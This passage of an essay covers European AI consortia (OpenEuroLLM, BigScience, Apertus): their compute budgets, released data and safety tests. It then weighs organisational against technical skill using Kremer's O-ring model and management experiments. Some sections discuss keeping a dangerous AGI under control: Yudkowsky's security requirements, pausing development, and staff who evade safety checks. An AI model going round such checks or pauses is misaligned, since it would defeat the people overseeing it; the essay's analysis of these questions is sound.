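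That gap is small because of work by individual companies, not consortia. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compared seven leading open models, each built by a single company. Prelude performs almost as well as a good company-built model of its size, but it cannot yet hold a conversation, and nobody would choose it over Kimi for difficult work.

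Computing power explains most of this. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion at a time. At BLOOM's efficiency, OpenEuroLLM's grant of 10 million GPU-hours would provide about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That would train a model like K3 on only 5.7 trillion tokens, fewer than Prelude was trained on. Newer chips on some of the four machines would raise that number, but experiments would use some of the hours. The consortium has started on a model with 32 billion weights. By the same calculation, training it on 10 trillion tokens would use more than half of the grant, which helps explain why Hajič keeps asking for more.

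### Outputs that scores miss

Much of what these projects produced has outlasted their models. BigScience left a 1.6-terabyte multilingual dataset called ROOTS. Akiki and colleagues recount that it also produced a legal guide from a week in which 30 scholars examined the law on language models in different countries. BigCode's work is still in use, and OpenEuroLLM lists StarCoder data among Prelude's sources. A company starting a new model today would have little reason to use BigScience's model, BLOOM, but it could save months by using a dataset that somebody else has already cleaned.

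OpenEuroLLM has published its training code, logs and test results, along with most of the data. It saved a copy of Prelude about every 20 billion tokens during training and released copies from different stages, so researchers can study how abilities develop without paying for a training run. With partners, it has also trained small reference models in individual languages, which others can use as a baseline for testing new methods. It keeps shared copies of candidate datasets on several supercomputers so that each team doesn't have to download and store its own. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) similarly released its web data, instruction data and code.

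Joint projects also train people, though this benefit is harder to count. Mistral's first model paper lists 18 authors, three of whom (Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang) had worked on BLOOM. They might have joined a company like Mistral anyway, but few other places in Europe could have given them experience with such a large training run. France's grant of computing time for BLOOM may have helped European AI as much by training engineers as by producing the model.

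Apertus has the best reuse figures. Ibrahim reports that by September 2026 it had more than 4 million downloads and more than 100 modified versions, and had been used in at least 70 places. Downloads are a poor measure of reuse because an automated system can fetch the same model repeatedly. Linåker and colleagues also cite a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads.

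The 70 deployments are better evidence. For some of them, a slightly weaker model that runs on the owner's computers is preferable to a stronger one that doesn't. DCOD reports that the canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with Apertus. A newsroom in Basel uses it to search the cantonal parliament's debates for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

### Safety results

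BigScience tested its language model, BLOOM, for bias in English and French using pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. BLOOM rated the more stereotyped sentence as more likely about half the time, as a model with no leaning either way would. The test covers a narrow set of stereotypes, and BigScience had set no score that BLOOM needed to reach.

BigCode tested how often StarCoder wrote insecure code. About 40% of the base model's usable answers were insecure, compared with 42% for OpenAI's code-cushman-001. The project's openness and ethical review had not made the code noticeably safer, probably because both models learned from similarly flawed public code. The test gave users a reason to check the model's code before running it.

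The Apertus team came closest to stating a safety objective and then measuring it. It wanted to stop the model from reciting its training text, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. During training, the team left about 2% of the tokens out of the error calculation, always skipping the same ones when a passage recurred, so that the model never learned a complete passage. To test whether this worked, the team planted extracts from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. The finished models reproduced these hardly better than extracts they had never seen.

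The developers have since become more careful in their claims. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative stated on the project's home page, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, that the model "prevents memorization" and removes personal data. By November it promised only techniques for doing so. The newer wording is fairer, because a test on planted books cannot rule out leaks of other text.

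*A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists more evaluation of AI safety, in all the official EU languages, among OpenEuroLLM's goals, but the project has not yet reported on this work. The results in the release note for Prelude, its base model, cover language and general ability. The consortium states that it has not aligned the model or filtered it for safety, and that Prelude will not refuse a dangerous request. That is normal for a base model, but the conversational version is due within weeks. Government institutes have found that safety behaviour varies between languages, so a safety score in English alone would not meet the consortium's goal.

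## Whether organisational skill matters as much as technical skill

OpenEuroLLM waited months for its main computing grant, and better engineers could not have shortened the wait. Delays like this lend weight to the claim that organisational skill matters as much as technical skill, and its supporters reason roughly as follows:

1. Building a powerful AI system, and keeping it under control, takes many people.
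2. Their work fails if nobody has clear authority, if incentives reward the wrong things or if security is poor.
3. Technical talent cannot repair these failures.
4. Organisational skill therefore deserves as much weight as technical skill.

The second premise is easy to accept. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board, yet Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public without the board's clearance. The first premise is too strong. Mistral's paper on its first model lists only 18 authors, so a small team can build a useful model, though restraining a dangerous one may take more people. The third is also too strong, because engineers can repair some organisational failures. FlexOlmo's design, for example, could let a consortium settle a dispute over a publisher's archive by removing one part of the model.

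Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because "as much weight" can mean at least three things:

- Both skills are equally necessary, so a project that lacks either one fails.
- Both are equally scarce, so good organisers are as hard to find as good researchers.
- Both are equally valuable at the margin, so a small improvement in either helps the project by the same amount.

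The premises support only the claim that organisational skill is necessary, not that it matters as much as technical skill. A training run also needs a building with a roof, but that doesn't make roofers as important to the project as engineers. Project leaders deciding whom to hire next need to know which skill would add more, and funders deciding what training to pay for also need to know which is scarcer.

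### A model in which every part has to work

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled work in which one bad mistake can ruin the whole product. The economist took the name from the seals that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model,

expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where n is the number of tasks, k is capital (for an AI project, mainly chips), α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made a mistake. Each q is a worker's skill at one task, meaning the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining everything or a certain loss of 5%. Ten tasks at 0.95 each leave only 60% of the value.

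To apply this to a consortium, we can hold the number of chips fixed and group the tasks into two, so that

success = T × O

where T is technical quality and O is organisational quality. The values below are only an illustration.

| Technical quality | Organisational quality | Success | Gain from adding 0.1 to technical quality | Gain from adding 0.1 to organisational quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
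| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

In the first row, perfecting the technical work raises success from 0.45 to 0.50, while a modest improvement in the organisation raises it to 0.54. Improving either skill is equally valuable only when the two are equally good, so an organiser who accepts the model should work on whichever is weaker. In the first row, improving the organisation is the better use of money unless it costs more than 1.8 times as much as an equal technical improvement.

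In percentage terms, whether organisational skill matters as much as technical skill depends on how we group the tasks. If success is technical quality multiplied by organisational quality (O), a 1% improvement in either raises success by 1%. But if the technical work consisted of three tasks, each of quality t, success would be t³ × O, and a 1% improvement in t would raise success by about 3%.

In Kremer's model, firms bid most for a skilled worker when their other workers are already skilled, because each worker's skill adds more to output when the others are skilled too. A laboratory of brilliant engineers therefore loses more from a bad director than a mediocre laboratory does.

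Kremer's O-ring model assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds a second kind of work, in which they can. Shared AI projects involve both kinds. If a volunteer writes poor test questions, the organisers can delete them and ask someone else, but they cannot fix mistakes in a training run this way. The O-ring model therefore suits a consortium's central work, such as training, much better than peripheral tasks such as writing test questions.

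In Kremer's model, when tasks follow one another, the most skilled workers do the later ones, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, and he painted the face and hands. On this reasoning, a consortium should put its most careful organisers in charge of the final data check and the release decision. That works only if somebody catches early mistakes before the next stage begins, as BigScience's designers did when they found whole web addresses in their tokenizer.

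*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends the model to machines that take over some of the tasks. Workers then have more time for the tasks that remain, and doing those well becomes worth more. If AI writes most of a consortium's code, the bottleneck could become persuading a ministry to release computing time or getting 20 members to agree on a licence. But AI can also chase progress reports and compare plans, so it may reduce the organisers' work too.

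### The argument applied to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, set out a demanding version of the argument in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in November 2017. He lists what a project would need before anyone could trust it to build artificial general intelligence. Its leaders must understand the danger and have real control over the technology. The project must keep its research secret, protect it from theft and commit itself credibly to the common good. Someone with a deep understanding of alignment must have the power to act on it. The project also needs enough money, talent and computing power to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals.

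He grades each requirement by level. A project reaches the lowest level of security if strangers cannot walk freely through its building. Its security is adequate only if a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the code secretly.

Yudkowsky argues that if a project with adequate secrecy merges with one with weaker secrecy, the combined project has the weaker level. This rule is stricter than Kremer's multiplication. If success equals the smaller of 0.9 and 0.5, raising the 0.9 has no effect. A consortium that recruits a sixth member for its excellent engineers could therefore lose more through that member's poor security than it gains.

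Four of Yudkowsky's six requirements are mainly organisational. Yet he calls the difficulty of getting people who understand alignment "the real killer", because he knows of no clear instructions that a project short of such people could follow to improve. He treats good organisation as necessary but not as the hardest part. His standards also depend on his own scenario, in which a leak of the code would probably kill everyone, and a reader who doubts that scenario could reasonably accept less secrecy.

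A narrower version of the argument applies to the plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and to pause whenever the tests are worrying. Even if the technical side works, somebody has to order a pause that may last for months, with no restart date, and managers have to find other work for the people who were making the system more capable. Staff who disagree with the pause can take what they know to a competitor, and engineers who think the safety checks are for show will look for ways round them. A written rule is not enough, because staff need to accept the reasons for it before a pause comes.

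A long pause would be harder for a consortium to manage than for a company, because employers could recall the engineers they had lent and the project's allocation of public computing time might expire. The members could agree in advance who would pay the staff during a pause and what the staff would work on. The argument is plausible, but it does not show how often this difficulty would defeat a project.

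Ben Kuhn, who has managed teams at Anthropic, writes in an essay on running large projects that during crises he cleared his schedule and spent at least six hours a day organising. In one case, Anthropic was preparing a training run on a partner's chips, and performance was poor. The partner assigned dozens of people to the problem, but they worked on the wrong improvements because Anthropic had given the partner an outdated benchmark. Kuhn held calls with his counterpart at 9am and 6pm to pass information between the two companies faster. Nearly every step that held up the run involved passing on or interpreting information rather than writing code.

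Kuhn thinks the best project managers are often not the strongest engineers, but he says he could do the job because he knew enough about the technology to set most priorities himself. He thinks handing a critical project to a manager who knows less loses more than it saves. Some of his value as an organiser therefore came from technical knowledge, which complicates the division into T and O. A consortium that hires a programme manager with little technical background and no authority may get little for its money. Kuhn's account comes from one manager at a successful company, but it is unusually good evidence about what slows work between two organisations because he explains where the time went.

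### Which people are hard to find

Asya Bergal, who makes grants at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that AI safety has too few people who start organisations and run programmes to bring others into the field. She thinks many of the people that leading safety groups are hiring for research and policy could do this work, and would achieve more by doing it. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

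In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes or seemed likely to. Asked for the four strongest influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. The most common answer was university student groups, at 25%. Organisers evidently can change what people work on, but the survey could not include those who attended the same programmes and then left the field, and the team was assessing its own grants.

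Recruiters describe a similar shortage. Research posts in AI safety often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while posts for programme managers and other organisers may attract five or fewer. Fellowships were on course to train 2,000–2,500 researchers in 2026 and about 300 organisers, fundraisers and communicators, or one for every seven or eight researchers. That ratio alone doesn't show whether there are too few. The people who report the shortage tend to run or fund the programmes meant to end it.

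A lack of qualified applicants does not show that a job is valuable. The pay or status may be poor, or employers may require knowledge of AI safety that the job hardly needs. Running a consortium also takes somewhat different skills from running a fellowship or student group, because its organisers have to negotiate with ministries, chip suppliers and rival companies. Technical skill can also be scarcer than organisational skill, as the Polish foundation SpeakLeash found.

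### Experiments on management

The strongest evidence that organisation matters comes from Indian textile mills. Comparing well-run and badly run firms can mislead, because profitable firms may find it easier to adopt good practices. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which firms got free help from consultants.

J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes an experiment covering 17 firms with 28 plants. Consultants diagnosed problems at every firm, then spent four months helping 11 of the firms adopt practices from a list of 38, such as recording defects by type, maintaining machines before they broke and keeping the factory floor tidy. Defects fell by about half in the plants they helped, and productivity rose by about 17% within a year.

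The researchers returned eight or nine years after the experiment. The World Bank's *The Toyota way or Entropy?* reports that the plants had lost about 40% of their management improvement but were still well ahead of the other plants, and that their labour productivity was an estimated 35% higher as a result of the help. *Do Management Interventions Last?*, a later journal article, reports that the plants had dropped about half of the practices. The most common reason was the arrival of a new plant manager. Managers tended to drop displays, written procedures and routines that needed attention every day, and to keep practices that had quickly improved quality or reduced stocks.

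AI projects probably would not see a gain of the same size. Many of the mills had no proper system for storing yarn, whereas AI developers already log their experiments in detail. A mill's owner could also order the staff to cooperate, but nobody in a consortium has that authority over another member's employees. The follow-up findings apply better to AI, because staff on loan to a shared project come and go even more often than plant managers. A consortium should choose a few routines that quickly prove useful, since a newcomer is likely to abandon the rest.

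The experiment changed only management, so it cannot show whether management matters as much as technical skill. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) compared several influences on productivity, using a survey of about 35,000 American factories. Management practices accounted for more than 20% of the variation, at least as much as research spending, information technology or the workforce's education and skills. But the practices were not randomly assigned, so successful factories may again have found them easier to adopt.

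Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, came closest to testing whether organisational and technical skill are equally valuable. They recruited 555 people for a laboratory experiment and randomly assigned each manager to four different teams of three. Improving the manager by one standard deviation, enough to move an average manager ahead of about 84% of the others, raised a team's result by 0.28 standard deviations. Improving the workers' average skill at the tasks by one standard deviation raised it by 0.26. In a South American grocery chain, the researchers estimated that better managers raised sales by 25% and better workers by 18%. They also cite an earlier study in which workers mattered somewhat more than managers.

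These results support valuing organisational skill as much as technical skill, at least in small teams doing work that most adults can learn quickly. They are weaker evidence about a training run, where someone who cannot find a fault across hundreds of chips may contribute nothing. Weidmann and colleagues also found that teams did slightly worse when the person keenest to be manager got the job than when a lottery decided, which may be relevant to BigScience because most of its chairs volunteered.

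Computer games are closer to AI development, because a producer has to coordinate dozens of programmers and a large budget. Mollick (2012), in *People and process, suits and innovators*, found that differences between middle managers affected revenue much more than differences between people in innovative roles. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Middle Managers May Be the Most Important People in Your Company* reports that, across 854 games, producers explained 22.3% of the variation in revenue, designers just over 7%, and the companies themselves 21.3%.

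The share of variation a factor explains does not measure its importance. Suppose every project has a technical quality of 0.9, while organisational quality ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. Organisation then explains all the variation in success, although a technical failure would ruin any of the projects. In Mollick's comparison, designers may have explained little of the variation because companies rarely give large budgets to bad designers. The comparison also did not cover programmers, whose work is closest to that of AI engineers.

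The clearest claim that organisational skill matters as much as technical skill comes from research on teams of scientists, but it also has the weakest support. *Organizational change readiness for team science* (2026) argues that expertise is not enough and that success "depends equally" on whether an institution has prepared its policies, culture and infrastructure for collaboration. This is a conceptual paper about universities, and it measures neither expertise nor institutional readiness. Its list of obstacles is more useful, and includes promotion rules that reward individual achievement and a shortage of project managers, both of which are likely to trouble a consortium with many academic members. Cummings and Kiesler's finding that coordination predicts good outcomes is consistent with the paper's argument, but they did not compare the value of coordination with that of better scientists.

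### Computing power and a few good researchers

Sceptics can reply that AI progress depends mostly on computing power rather than on either kind of skill. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Computing power explained 80–90% of the performance of the leading models on one broad benchmark. Across all the models, the developer explained only 14–18% of the differences in performance.

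Kremer's formula shows how this could happen, because it caps skill at 1 but sets no upper limit on capital. The computing used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold in the period. If α were 0.3, that growth alone would multiply output by about 13, whereas raising organisational quality from 0.5 to 1 would only double it.

But somebody has to obtain the computing, as Domyn did by winning a public contest and raising private money. Mertens and colleagues measure what developers achieve with a given amount of computing, so the effect of any skill used to obtain it appears in their results as an effect of computing. In the formula, too, extra chips benefit a project with an organisational quality of 1 twice as much as one with 0.5.

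Most shared projects also work well below the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency matters more. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold. Some developers of smaller models used computing up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Better data, methods or organisation could each explain such gaps, and the study cannot separate them. However, two models from a single company can differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, which suggests that efficiency depends more on the particular model or team than on how the company as a whole is run.

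A related objection is that a few exceptional researchers do most of the important work. BigScience's organisers accept that a few of its groups could have built a model alone. This is a good reason to keep the training team small, which also makes coordination easier. It is a much weaker reason to do without someone who can recruit those researchers, get them chips and decide whether to release what they build.

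### Judging organisations by their results

People tend to conclude that a successful organisation was well run, and then credit its success to the way it was run. BigScience's 30 working groups seem sensible partly because the project produced BLOOM. If the final run had failed, as the large trial model did, observers might have blamed the number of groups instead of a technical fault. Interviews with developers of well-known models and Kuhn's essay have the same weakness.

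Experiments with random assignment have addressed this objection for textile mills and small laboratory teams. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI consortia, and ARIA cancelled its non-profit before anyone could see how a carefully designed host performed. A public funder could begin to gather this evidence at modest cost. EuroHPC, for example, already awards computing time to AI teams. It could offer an experienced programme manager to half of them, chosen by lottery, and record which teams deliver what they promised and when. Collecting enough teams would take several years.

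### When good organisation makes things worse

The most serious objection is that a well-organised project can build a dangerous system sooner. Suppose that a finished system is safe with probability R, that a safe system is worth 1 and that an unsafe one does harm of L. The expected value of the project is then

T × O × [R − (1 − R) × L]

With L = 9, the part in brackets is zero when R is 0.9. If R is 0.95, raising organisational quality from 0.5 to 0.6 in a project with a technical quality of 0.9 increases the expected value from 0.225 to 0.27. If R is 0.8, the same improvement lowers the expected value from −0.45 to −0.54, because the project is more likely to finish something it should not have built.

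Supporters of the argument can rightly answer that organisational skill also raises R, because a project needs it to give a safety officer real authority and to back that officer's decision to stop. But this means that finishing work and stopping it are separate abilities, and an organiser may have only one. Kuhn's methods, such as a detailed plan and constant focus on the goal, help a team finish but may make stopping harder, since people who have spent months working towards a launch date will not want to miss it.

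Skill at building coalitions carries a similar risk. Yudkowsky warned that persuading another rich organisation or government to start a project will, by default, create one with too little understanding of alignment. The European Future AI Initiative took considerable skill to assemble, but detailed accounts of its launch mention no safety aim.

A funder that asks applicants only for proof of good management could choose the team most likely to complete a dangerous system. It should also ask for evidence that applicants can stop, such as an occasion when they delayed or cancelled a release they badly wanted to make.
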